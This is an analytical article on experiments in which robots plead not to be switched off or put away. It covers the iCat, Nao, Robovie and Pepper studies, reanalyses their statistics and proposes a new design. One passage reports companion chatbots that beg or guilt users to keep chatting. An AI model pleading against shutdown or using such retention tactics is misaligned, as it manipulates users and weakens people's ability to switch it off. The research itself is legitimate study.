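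A robot's protests may have no effect when a human experimenter insists on continuing. Horstmann and colleagues describe a repeat of one of Milgram's obedience experiments in which a robot played the student receiving the shocks. In the original, the student begged for the experiment to stop. With the robot, every participant followed the instructions up to the maximum of 450 volts. The tower experiments did not put this pressure on participants, but they also differed in the robot, the task and the supposed harm, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the experimenter's authority.

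### A robot sent to the closet

A robot put away in a closet is closer to being switched off than one that loses a tower. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, studied how 90 children in the United States judged putting a robot in a closet. Each of the three age groups (9, 12 and 15) had 30 children, with equal numbers of boys and girls. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. It showed the child an aquarium, asked for help with a ball that was in its way, played "I Spy" and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave it.

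During Robovie's turn to guess, a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that being put away didn't matter to it. Robovie replied that it did matter and that the remark had hurt its feelings. At the closet door it said it was scared: "It's dark in there, and I'll be all by myself."

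An interview of about 50 minutes followed. Of all the children, 54% said that it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet. For a person in a similar situation the figure was 98%, and for a broom it was zero. The answers varied with age:

| Percentage of children who | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| said putting Robovie in the closet was not all right | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
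| said stopping its turn was not all right | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| agreed with Robovie that it was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |

Kahn and colleagues counted a "not all right" answer as a moral judgement only if the child gave a reason based on fairness or welfare and thought it would be wrong even in a country where people always put robots in closets. Otherwise, a child might just think that a closet is a bad place for an expensive machine. By this standard, 31% of the children made a moral judgement about Robovie and 74% made one about a person. Only 14% thought that nobody could own Robovie, and 11% that nobody could sell it.

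The children also had no settled view of what Robovie was. While 60% said it had feelings, only 14% called it a living being, and 38% would not commit either way. At the end, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, and 81% said the child was wrong.

Like the iCat study, this experiment had no silent robot for comparison, so it cannot show how much the protest contributed to these judgements. The broom is not an adequate substitute because, unlike Robovie, it had not shown anyone an aquarium or asked for a hug. More children objected to interrupting Robovie's turn in the game than to putting it in the closet, so part of their disapproval may have been about breaking the rules of a game they were playing themselves.

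The children also had no decision to make. During the scene, 58% looked at the first experimenter, but only about 4% made a spoken response that the researchers recorded. Children are used to letting adults run things, so their silence does not mean that they approved. But it does show that children can judge something to be wrong without trying to stop it.

### Language models and pleas since 2025

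A robot or chatbot run by a language model could answer a person's arguments instead of playing a prepared line. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have required people to switch off or delete such a system while it asks them not to.

The closest study, *When a feature becomes a bug* (Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues, 2026), used a written scenario. It asked 519 people online to imagine owning a home robot with a manufacturing defect that might cause only minor errors but might also endanger the household. The manufacturer urgently wants them to reset the robot, which will erase its memories. The robot pleads with them not to do it and appeals to their shared history. Each participant saw one of six pictures of the robot, with a male or female face that was fully human, ambiguous or clearly robotic. They then rated how certain they were that they would deactivate it,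 from 0 (definitely not) to 10 (absolutely certain).

The researchers show the average answers only in graphs, but their table of results allows a rough calculation. The squared ratings of the 495 people in the analysis add up to 37,994, and differences between people account for about 3,400 of this, so

$$\text{average rating} \approx \sqrt{\frac{37{,}994 - 3{,}400}{495}} \approx 8.4$$

Most people were therefore fairly sure they would reset the robot. By the same calculation, their expected discomfort was just under 4 out of 10.

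People who more readily attribute minds to animals, machines or the weather were less willing to reset the robot, by about a third of a point for each point on a ten-point scale. This tendency explained only about 4% of the variation in willingness that the other factors left unexplained. More empathetic people expected more discomfort but were not significantly less willing to reset the robot. The robot's appearance did not significantly affect the decision.

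Hromatko and colleagues describe these answers as behavioural choices, but participants only imagined the robot and had no button to press, which made it easy to be firm. The possible danger to the household also gave them a good reason to reset the robot, which people in the Nao studies did not have. Because the robot pleaded in every version of the story, the average of 8.4 might have been at least as high without the plea.

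Research on companion chatbots has compared pleading with not pleading, but for ending a conversation rather than switching off a robot. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports on a study of chatbots that try to keep users who say goodbye. Some beg ("Please don't leave, I need you!"), while others press the user with questions or ignore the goodbye. All six tactics kept people chatting longer and exchanging more messages than when the chatbot did not try to keep them. Some participants said they felt angry, guilty or creeped out.

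Both begging users to stay and ignoring their goodbye delayed them. Staying longer does not necessarily mean giving in, because a user may be writing back to complain. The stakes are much lower than in a switch-off experiment, since a user who leaves a chat can return to the same chatbot the next day.

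## How often a plea prevents switching off, and how long it delays it

Nobody left the iCat on in 2007. About three in ten people left a pleading Nao on in 2018, and in 2024 a third did not switch it off, at least at first. The three studies also differ in nearly everything else that could affect the result:

| | iCat, 2007 | Nao, 2018 | Nao, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Cat-like desktop robot | Small humanoid | Small humanoid |
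| Instruction | An order, on paper and again by walkie-talkie | An offer over loudspeakers | An order, before the task |
| Plea | "You are not going to switch me off are you?" | "No! Please do not switch me off!", and that it is scared | "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." |
| Silent control group | No | Yes, 42 people | No |
| Left on after the plea | 0 of 38 | 13 of 43 | 35 of 106, including people who did not know what to do |
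| What the clock measured | From the order to the dial at "off", including the plea | From the end of the plea to the first push, for people who pushed | From the end of the plea to the press, or to telling the experimenter |

### The rates and their margins

With groups this small, each percentage needs a margin of error. The simplest formula fails for the iCat, because it gives a margin of zero when nobody left the robot on, as if 38 people could settle the matter for everyone. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a share $\hat p$ among $n$ people, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

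$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If $\hat p$ is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end shrinks to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which for 38 people is $3.84/41.84$, or about 9%. The four groups come out like this:

| Group | Left on | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCat 2007, plea | 0 of 38 | 0% | 0 to 9% |
| Nao 2018, plea | 13 of 43 | 30% | 19 to 45% |
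| Nao 2018, no plea | 1 of 42 | 2% | 0.4 to 12% |
| Nao 2024, plea | 35 of 106 | 33% | 25 to 42% |

The 2024 interval lies inside the 2018 interval for the pleading Nao, so these results give no reason to think that either plea was more effective. The iCat's interval ends well below the start of both, and chance is a poor explanation for that gap (Fisher's exact test gives $p < .001$ for 2007 against 2018). However, the intervals account only for chance, not for differences in how the researchers counted or the fact that most participants were students.

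### What the plea added in 2018

Subtracting the silent group from the pleading group in 2018 gives the effect of the plea on the decision:

$$\frac{13}{43} - \frac{1}{42} = 30.2\% - 2.4\% \approx 28 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% interval for this difference is about 13 to 43 percentage points. About 98 of 100 people like these participants would switch off a silent Nao, and about 70 of 100 would switch off a pleading one.

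The odds ratio looks more dramatic. The odds of leaving the robot on were 13 to 30 with a plea and 1 to 41 without, so

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{13/30}{1/41} \approx 18$$

with an interval from roughly 2 to 140. The interval is so wide because of one person. The variance of the logarithm of an odds ratio is approximately the sum of one divided by each of the four counts:

$$\frac{1}{13} + \frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{41} \approx 1.13$$

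Almost 90% of this total comes from the single participant who left a silent Nao on. If that person had pressed the button, the odds ratio would be infinite, and if one more person had left the silent robot on, it would fall to about 9. The difference between the two shares is the better figure to quote, because the same changes would move it only to 30 or 25 percentage points. People were about 13 times as likely to leave the robot on when it pleaded, even though the odds ratio is 18.

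Only Horstmann and colleagues randomly assigned some people to a silent robot and others to a pleading one, so the plea's effect can't be calculated from the other two studies. Their 2% figure for the silent robot may not apply to the 2024 study in Debrecen, where it would give the plea an effect of about 31 points. The 2% comes from people who were alone in a room with an offer they could ignore. In Debrecen, a clear instruction might have lowered the figure for a silent robot to zero. The experimenter behind the partition might equally have raised it, since anyone who asked what to do would have counted as not switching the robot off.

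People sometimes refuse even when the robot has made no plea. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, told people in Glasgow to hit a humanoid Pepper robot after about ten minutes with it, and stopped them once they stood up to do so. Three of the 65 people in their analysis refused, although Pepper had not objected. Hitting a robot with a mallet is much more drastic than pressing a button, so this 5% isn't a good estimate of how many people in Debrecen would have refused without a plea. But it shows why we can't assume that nobody would have refused when a study has no control group.

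### Why nobody left the iCat on

In the 2024 study, Őrsi and colleagues clearly instructed participants to switch the robot off, and 35 people still did not do so when it pleaded. This makes it less likely that the 2007 and 2018 results differed because participants were ordered to switch the robot off in 2007 but only given the option in 2018.

The orders differed slightly, however, because only the iCat's players heard theirs again when they had to act. Hearing a human voice repeat the order might make it harder to ignore. But in the later Kyoto experiment, Bartneck and colleagues replaced the voice with an alarm clock, and all 62 participants apparently still turned the dial to "off".

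The 2024 count is a bigger difficulty because, according to the article, everyone in Debrecen eventually switched the robot off. Bartneck and colleagues counted only whether the dial reached "off", regardless of how long it took or what people said. By that rule, the 2024 result would be 0 of 106, and there would be no gap between the two studies.

The 2024 rule could also have changed the 2007 result. Players who argued with the iCat and delayed were counted as switching it off. If an experimenter had been a few steps away, some of them might have turned round and said they did not know what to do. In Debrecen, they would then have been counted among the 35.

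The article does not report how many of those 35 meant to refuse, so it is unclear how much the 2024 study weakens the explanation by instruction. If ten or fewer did, the difference from zero in 38 could be chance ($p \approx .06$ or higher). If most did, an instruction is clearly not enough to make everyone comply.

The way Horstmann and colleagues classified people's actions can't explain why 13 people left the robot on in the 2018 study. They counted even a failed attempt to switch the robot off as switching it off, which if anything lowers that number.

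The type of robot might also matter, since people could find a humanoid harder to switch off than a plastic cat. The Kyoto experiment is some evidence against this. Robovie II has a more human shape than the iCat and spoke exactly the same lines, yet none of its 35 partners left it on (0 to 10%). A humanlike body is evidently not enough to make people leave a robot on, though something more particular to the Nao, such as its small size, could still play a part.

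The wording of the pleas fits the results better. The iCat and Robovie expressed disbelief and asked a question, but in the lines that Bartneck and colleagues quote, they neither asked outright to stay on nor gave a reason. Both Nao pleas contained a "please" and a fear, and the most common reasons people gave in 2018 for leaving the robot on echoed these. None of the 100 people in the two experiments with the disbelieving plea left the robot on, while 48 of the 149 who heard a frightened Nao count as not having switched it off.

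That is only a pattern across four experiments. The robots that said they were afraid were all Naos, and the others were iCats or Robovies, so the effect of the words cannot be separated from the effect of the robot. Comparing two pleas from the same robot, with the same instruction to participants, would separate them, but none of these studies did this.

The warning that switching off the robot would erase its memory and personality should have made people more reluctant, so it doesn't help explain the figure of zero. It might conceivably have had the opposite effect, by making the erasure look like a planned and necessary step in the research.

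The simplest explanation for all three results is that the studies differed in whether people were free to leave the robot on and in how their responses were coded. In the 2018 study, people could leave the Nao on without disobeying anyone, and in the 2024 study, people could be counted as "didn't turn off" because they asked a question. Neither was true of the iCat study. A frightened plea may well be more effective than a disbelieving one, but we can explain the results without assuming so.

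### How much delay the plea caused

In the 2018 experiment, people took about 5 seconds longer on average to switch the robot off when it pleaded. The confidence interval, calculated without assuming equal variance in the two groups, is about 1 to 10 seconds.

Nearly all of that delay came after functional conversations, when the plea added about 10 seconds (interval 1 to 19). After social conversations it added about 1 second (−1.5 to 3.7), a range that includes no delay.

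The 10-second figure rests on 14 people, a few of whom must have waited very long. Their published mean of 14.4 seconds and standard deviation of 15.4 even set limits on the longest wait. It must have been at least about 30 seconds, and it cannot have been more than

$$\text{mean} + \text{SD} \times \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}} = 14.4 + 15.4 \times \frac{13}{\sqrt{14}} \approx 68 \text{ seconds}$$

If one person waited for a minute, the other 13 would average 10.8 seconds, compared with 14.4 for all 14. A long wait could have raised the 2024 average in the same way, since the standard deviation of those times also exceeds their mean.

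*Common mistakes in biostatistics* recommends the median for data this lopsided, because a few extreme values hardly affect it. None of the three studies reports a median hesitation time, which is the time by which half of the people have acted.

### The people without a time

The 2018 averages also leave out the 13 people who heard the plea and never pressed the button, whom it affected most. A more persuasive plea could shorten the average delay if it made all the hesitant people refuse.

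In the 2024 study, Őrsi and colleagues timed everyone, and the overall average was 19.6 seconds. Their regression implies averages of about 14 seconds for the 71 people who switched the robot off and about 31 seconds for the 35 who did not. Counting only those who switched it off, as under the 2018 rule, would have made the published figure nearly a third lower.

Inventing a time for the 13 people who left the robot on in 2018 doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends mostly on the time chosen. Counting them as having waited two minutes, roughly until the experimenter came back, raises the average after a plea from 10 seconds to 43.

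A better measure is the share of people who had pressed the button by a given moment, since it needs no time for those who never did. The formula for the longest possible wait allows a rough estimate of this share. Everyone timed with a silent Nao must have pressed within about 15 seconds. After a plea, those who pressed did so within about 24 seconds if the conversation had been social and within 68 if it had been functional. From then on, the share who had pressed stayed at 70% with a plea and 98% without.

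The experimenter returned after a couple of minutes. By then, the 13 participants who left the robot on had waited longer than anyone who switched it off, so they were probably not just slow people whom the experimenter interrupted. Anyone could draw the exact curves from the published data set.

### Why the averages cannot be ranked

According to Oberlender and Erel, researchers treat the time people take to turn off a robot as a sign of how alive it seems or how much empathy people feel for it. The best-known averages are 34.5 seconds for the clever, polite iCat, 19.6 for the Nao in 2024 and 14.4 for the functional Nao in 2018. Interpreted this way, they would suggest that people found the iCat the most alive.

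But these figures describe different kinds of group. The 34.5 seconds belong to the slowest of four groups, with eight people in it, and the 14.4 seconds also belong to the slowest group in their study. The 19.6 seconds are an average over all 106 participants. Choosing the same kind of group from each study changes the order:

| Average in seconds after a plea | iCat, 2007 | Nao, 2018 | Nao, 2024 |
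|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest group reported | 34.5 | 14.4 | 45.2 |
| Everyone with a time | 19.0 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
| Only people who switched the robot off | 19.0 | 10.0 | about 14 |

The iCat comes second in the top row, level with the 2024 Nao in the middle one and first at the bottom.

Even if the groups matched, the times would not be comparable, because only the 2007 times include the time the robot spent pleading. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the lines that Bartneck and colleagues quote take nearly seven seconds. The 2018 plea was about as long, so if Horstmann and colleagues had timed people in the 2007 way, their 14.4 seconds would have been about 21. The difference in timing method is therefore larger than the 5 seconds that the plea added in 2018.

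Participants were also at different stages when timing began. Those playing with the iCat still had to put the game aside, those in the 2018 study had only just learned that they could switch the robot off, and those in the 2024 study were already about to do it. Riddoch and Cross stopped timing even earlier, when people began to stand up, and also left out those who refused.

Each average also includes the time people would have taken to switch off a silent robot. That time was 4.7 seconds for the Nao in 2018, but it is unknown for the iCat and for the Nao in Debrecen.

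## Why people hesitate or leave the robot on

The 2018 comparison with a silent Nao showed that a plea can stop people from pressing the button, but not why. Researchers have suggested good manners, respect for the robot's apparent will, pity, surprise and curiosity as reasons. Some people may also have been unsure what to do. Several of these explanations can apply to the same person, who might be startled at first and feel sorry for the robot a few seconds later.

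### A request calls for an answer

When someone asks for something, people usually listen, reply and give a reason if they refuse. According to the media equation, they follow such rules with machines too, without deciding to. Horstmann and colleagues explain that cues such as speech make people focus on what is familiar from dealing with humans instead of what they know about computers, such as that a computer has no feelings. Oberlender and Erel cite an experiment that suggests how automatic this is. People who had to sort the movements of a small ball on a dome by direction still took them as signs of willingness to interact, even when this conflicted with the sorting.

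The politeness explanation predicts delay more than refusal, because a polite person answers a plea but doesn't have to obey it. The iCat experiment fits this well. People argued with the robot and apologised to it, but all of them eventually turned the dial that switched it off.

People should also feel more bound by the rule with a partner than with a stranger. After the game in Eindhoven, Bartneck and colleagues had participants rate their partnership with the iCat. The average was about 4.5 for the polite robots and 3.6 for the insistent ones, which people switched off sooner. This support is weak, because the published means and standard deviations give $p \approx .08$ for the difference in ratings. In the 2024 experiment, participants who were the Nao's equal partners were not clearly more likely to leave it on than those who supervised it.

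The 2018 delays are harder to explain. The plea added about ten seconds with the functional robot, which had been counting off questions, but only about one second with the robot that had been joking and talking about its birthday, even though the latter seems to deserve more courtesy. Even if both robots set off the same social habits by speaking politely and taking turns, that would explain equal delays, but not a longer delay with the less sociable robot.

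Interviews can't easily refute this explanation, because people are thought to follow the rule without noticing. In the radio story *No Mercy For Robots*, Nass describes people who got poor answers from one computer and then did more colour matching for another across the room than for the unhelpful one, as if to teach it a lesson. According to the story, they very likely had no idea they were doing this. A participant who denies having been polite to a robot may therefore be wrong.

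### A robot with a will of its own

Unlike an ordinary request, an objection suggests that the robot has a preference about what happens to it. Horstmann and colleagues argue that people will see switching off such a robot as interfering with its freedom, which they would consider wrong to do to a person. They also argue that a robot looks especially autonomous when it behaves unexpectedly, for example by rebelling.

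The 2018 refusals fit this explanation. Far more people left the robot on if it objected, and six of the 14 who left it on said that they did not want to act against its will. But the counts would look the same if people had merely granted a request or felt sorry for the robot. A proper test would measure whether the plea made the Nao seem more autonomous, and whether people who saw it that way were more likely to leave it on. Horstmann and colleagues infer that perceived autonomy was the main cause of the hesitation because they found no effect of liking, but that leaves several other possible causes.

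The researchers' theory also led them to predict, wrongly, that the plea would work best after the social conversation. They now suggest that the plea changed people's view of the robot more after a functional conversation because it was the first sign that the robot had a will. This explanation is reasonable, but the result gives the theory little support because the theory could also have explained the opposite result.

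An older version of this idea, from Bartneck and colleagues, is that people hesitate because the robot seems alive. According to Riddoch and Cross, Bartneck and a co-author acknowledged in 2008 that this assumption had no empirical basis and was meant to stimulate discussion. In the Kyoto experiment, hesitation did not correlate significantly with how alive people rated the robot.

Harming a robot may also lead people to see a mind in it. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, found that people credited a robot with a greater capacity for pain if somebody harmed it than if nobody did. They found no evidence that the robot's ability to detect and simulate emotions changed this effect. Participants might therefore begin to see a robot as a possible victim partly because they are about to switch it off. However,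 believing that a robot can feel pain is different from believing that it has a will. Most people in the 2018 groups whose robot stayed silent also pressed the button within seconds, so the prospect of switching a robot off is not enough to stop most people.

### Pity for a frightened robot

Compassion was the most common reason people gave for leaving the Nao robot on in the 2018 experiment. If compassion explains their choice, a frightened plea should work better than a neutral request, and people should give something up to keep the robot on.

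The second prediction has some support from outside the switch-off studies. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa in which participants could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot for longer. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but once it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task. Sparing this robot meant doing more of the boring task, whereas people in the 2018 study gave up nothing by leaving the Nao on. Radboud University gives no figures, and some participants may just have wanted the noise to stop. Wieringa also found that people felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that pretended to be in distress, which fits pity better than irritation.

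People can pity a robot without liking it, just as they can feel sorry for a stranger's crying child or for a dog they would never want to own. Pity could therefore explain the hesitation even though liking the Nao did not predict how long people waited, and they waited longest with the version they liked less. Riddoch and Cross cite an experiment in which people who were generally more concerned about others waited longer before hitting a robotic bug, which makes the person's own sympathy more important than the robot's charm. The 2018 study also tested only whether liking predicted how long people waited, not whether it predicted their refusal to switch the robot off.

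Horstmann and colleagues write that the people who waited longest had a purely cognitive conflict, with no evidence of emotional distress, but the tests they report do not establish this. They tested whether the style of the conversation affected stress by changing how much people liked the robot. They did not report whether people who heard the plea were more stressed than those who didn't. That comparison would be a much better test of pity, and anyone could make it with their published data.

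### An outburst from a businesslike machine

Horstmann and colleagues prefer to explain their surprising result on delay as a "purely cognitive conflict". In their account, a participant forms an impression of the Nao as a machine during ten minutes of strictly task-related talk. When the Nao then says it is scared, the participant needs time to work out why, because the remark does not fit that impression. After a social conversation there is less to explain, because the robot has been making personal remarks all along.

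This explanation accounts for the long delay in one group and the short delays in the other three. It is also consistent with the lack of a clear difference in refusals, since someone who has made sense of the plea may still press the button. But the researchers came up with it to explain these results, so the results cannot be used to test it.

The iCat experiment offers a rough test of whether people hesitate longer when a robot's plea seems out of character. People hesitated longer with the polite iCat than with the one that had spent eight minutes insisting on its turn, even though begging for mercy seems more out of character for the insistent one. That is the opposite of what we would expect if such a clash slowed people down. Defenders of the idea can reply that the conflict is between machine-like behaviour and emotion, and that both versions had a personality from the start, as the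 instruction sheet said. On that view, neither version gave people much to puzzle over, and politeness must have lengthened the delay for some other reason.

In the 2024 Debrecen experiment, the plea came from a Nao that had asked some participants, the supervisors, for permission at every step. Like Horstmann and colleagues, Őrsi and colleagues explain their times by a contrast between the plea and the robot's earlier behaviour, but they say the contrast made people quicker to reject the plea and slower to accept it. Horstmann and colleagues timed the people who pressed the button, so they would expect a contrast to slow those people down. In Debrecen, the supervisors who pressed the button were the fastest group. Both explanations could be right if people find an order from a subordinate easy to dismiss and an emotion from a machine hard to understand, but nobody has tested that.

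The 2018 data allow a more direct check, because participants rated how clear the decision was and how certain they felt about it. If people who heard the functional robot plead were struggling with contradictory impressions, they should have given lower ratings than everyone else. Horstmann and colleagues report only the averages for the whole sample, so this comparison can't be made from the paper.

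### Waiting for what comes next

When a talking robot suddenly objects to being switched off, a curious person might wait to see whether it does anything else. Two of the people who left the Nao on in 2018 wondered whether the interaction would continue, and one participant in Debrecen told the experimenter, "I was curious to see what would happen." Horstmann and colleagues also use curiosity to explain why technology enthusiasts took longer to switch the robot off.

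People who hesitate out of curiosity should stop waiting soon after the robot stops talking. Curiosity therefore better explains why some people paused for ten or twenty seconds and then pressed the button than why others left the robot on until the experimenter came back.

Curious people could use the iCat's dial to play with its voice, but participants turned it too quickly to have experimented much. They may have already satisfied their curiosity, or they may have wanted to finish an unpleasant task quickly.

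People may also be curious about what happens when the robot shuts down, which would make them switch it off sooner. Seven of the people Riddoch and Cross interviewed were willing to hit a robot partly because they wanted to see whether it was as shatterproof as the experimenter had said.

### Not knowing what to do

Some participants may have had no particular feelings about the robot and just been afraid of making a mistake. They could have been unsure what the experimenter wanted, or whether switching the robot off would damage it.

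In the 2018 experiment, everyone had the same ambiguous instruction and unfamiliar button, yet nearly all the people whose Nao kept silent pressed it quickly. Uncertainty can therefore explain the effect of the plea only if the plea itself caused the uncertainty, which is quite possible. The announcement had just said that the computer was saving the data and that this might take some time. When the robot then called out "No!", a cautious person could have wondered whether switching it off would ruin the recording. The Register reports that a couple of people left the robot on because they did not want to mess up the experiment, although the one participant Horstmann and colleagues quote on this point worried about operating the robot incorrectly.

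The 2024 study provides the best evidence that people hesitate because they are uncertain what to do. Participants who were unsure could ask the experimenter, and they switched the Nao off once they were assured that doing so was safe and would not harm it. The robot had not withdrawn its request, so respect for its will cannot have been decisive for these people. Pity is harder to rule out, because the assurance also removed a reason to feel sorry for the robot. Some participants may also have taken the reassurance as a second instruction, since it came from the person in charge.

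Horstmann and colleagues mention a different kind of uncertainty, about whether it is right to switch off something that seems alive. An experimenter can explain what the experiment requires, but may not be able to settle whether switching off the robot is right. If a participant is still reluctant after a clear and reassuring answer, their doubt is probably moral rather than practical.

### Asking people why they hesitated

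Riddoch and Cross interviewed people about their hesitation just after it happened. The 65 interviewees were aged 18 to 83, and 25 were over 60, so they were far more varied than the students in the Nao studies. During their ten minutes with Pepper, people drew the robot, described its appearance, watched it pretend to vacuum and play the saxophone, and told it what to add to a shopping list. An experimenter behind a screen controlled what Pepper said.

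After a computer task, the experimenter gave the participant safety goggles and a mallet. She explained that the robot was shatterproof, meaning it would break safely and be easy to repair, and told the participant to hit it hard once on the head. If participants objected, she said it was just part of the experiment, and she stopped after a third objection. Anyone who stood up to hit the robot learned that they would not have to. She then asked open questions, such as what had been going through their mind, and avoided leading ones, such as whether they had felt sad.

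In the larger sample of 84 from which the interviews came, 75 people hesitated for less than 25 seconds. The interviewees mentioned many different things, and one person could mention several:

| What people mentioned | People (of 65) |
|---|---|
| Needing time to take in the task | 30 |
| Disliking the destruction of property | 30 |
| Damaging something expensive | 25 |
| Feeling torn, though they knew it was a machine | 24 |
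| Thinking it wasteful or unnecessary | 19 |
| The mallet, for example its weight | 18 |
| Feeling a connection to Pepper | 16 |
| Worrying about how Pepper might react | 13 |
| Seeing Pepper as weaker, like a child or a puppy | 9 |
| Planning how to do the most damage | 7 |
| Wondering whether it was a joke | 6 |

Many of these thoughts have nothing to do with seeing the robot as alive. A person weighing the mallet or wondering who will pay for repairs hesitates as visibly as one who feels sorry for Pepper. The expected reluctance also took different forms. Thirty-three people spoke of Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, but only 16 felt a connection to it.

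The 24 people who felt torn resemble the participants that Horstmann and colleagues imagine, caught between knowing that the robot is a machine and reacting to it as something more. But Pepper had made no emotional outburst. These people also described feeling upset, stressed and anxious, so their conflict was hardly purely cognitive. Some of the 13 who worried about Pepper's reaction expected it to plead, which it never did. One said, "I thought Pepper was going to scream at me."

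The table does not apply directly to switching a robot off, because people doing that don't need to think about the weight of a mallet or the cost of smashing the robot. Riddoch and Cross also count how many people mentioned each thought without reporting whether those people waited longer, so how common a thought was does not show how much it delayed people. A second person coded only six of the interviews, and illness prevented the two coders from discussing their differences, so the categories are largely one researcher's judgement.

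People may also have worked out their reasons afterwards, or told the interviewer what they thought she wanted to hear. Oberlender and Erel raise the second problem, the "good subject effect", about their own interviews, and tried to reduce it by telling participants that every answer was valuable.

### Delay without refusal

All 25 people who worried about the cost of damaging Pepper still agreed to hit it, though the worry may have slowed them down. Of everyone who agreed to hit the robot, 37 said they had not wanted to but thought the experiment required it. Similarly, a person who switches off a pleading Nao may be as reluctant as one who leaves it on, but give more weight to the instruction.

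Surprise and curiosity wear off, and people eventually understand the task, so these factors explain a delay better than a refusal. Pity and respect for the robot's will can last as long as the robot is on, so they could explain a refusal. The 2018 results are compatible with this distinction. The style of the conversation affected how long people took but had no clear effect on whether they left the robot on, and most of those who left it on mentioned its fear or its wishes. However, pity may have been just as common among the people who switched it off.

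Őrsi and colleagues interpret a quick decision to leave the robot on as fuller acceptance of its request than a slow one, and a quick decision to switch it off as firmer rejection. A long pause would then mean that the reasons on each side were about equally strong. If so, a more moving plea could slow down a person who would otherwise have switched the robot off without thinking, and speed up a person who would otherwise have been torn. Average hesitation would therefore be a poor measure of sympathy, even if nothing else affected how long people paused.

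### An experiment to separate the explanations

The 2018 plea was emotional, and after the functional conversation it was also unexpected. To separate the two effects, researchers could use a functional Nao and vary each factor independently. The robot would say "Please leave me switched on," and only in the emotional version would it add that it is scared. For half of the participants, the robot would make a similar remark twice before the final plea, for example when the experimenter switched off a lamp, so that the plea would not surprise them.

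Two more groups would complete the design. One would meet a silent robot, and the other a robot that makes an unrelated request at the same moment, such as "Please remember your coat when you leave." This request calls for an answer but does not object to anything. The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Longer delay after | More robots left on after |
|---|---|---|
| Social rule | any request, even about the coat | no firm prediction |
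| Apparent will | any plea to stay on | any plea to stay on |
| Pity | emotional pleas | emotional pleas |
| Conflict with the earlier impression | the unexpected emotional plea | no firm prediction |
| Surprise or curiosity | both unexpected pleas | no firm prediction |

The most informative comparison is between the unexpected unemotional plea and the expected emotional one. If surprise causes the delay and pity causes the refusals, people will take longer to switch the robot off after the unexpected plea but leave it on more often after the emotional one, a pattern that no single explanation in the table predicts.

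Any plea could make people unsure whether they should switch the robot off, so this uncertainty needs to be tested separately. The experimenter could tell half of the participants at the start that switching the robot off is harmless and that it must be off when they leave. In Debrecen, people heard that it was harmless only if they asked. If this information removes most of the plea's effect, many participants were probably worried about making a mistake. Another group could hear that switching the robot off is harmless but that they are free to leave it on, which would help separate this worry from obedience.

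The hardest part is making participants expect the emotional plea. Having the robot say twice beforehand that it is scared would also give them more time to pity it and to see it as having a will. The researchers could instead warn participants in writing that this model sometimes asks to stay on, but people might then dismiss the plea as a recording. Using both methods would help, since a result that appears with both is unlikely to come from the weakness of either.

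The experiment would also need many more people than the earlier ones. Suppose that 30% leave the robot on after an emotional plea and 15% after an unemotional one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual .05 level, the approximate number needed for each kind of plea is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.30 - 0.15)^2} \approx 118$$

Each kind of plea has an expected and an unexpected version, which makes four plea groups of 59 people each. The groups with the silent robot and the request about the coat bring the total to 354, about four times the 2018 sample, not counting the groups that test uncertainty.
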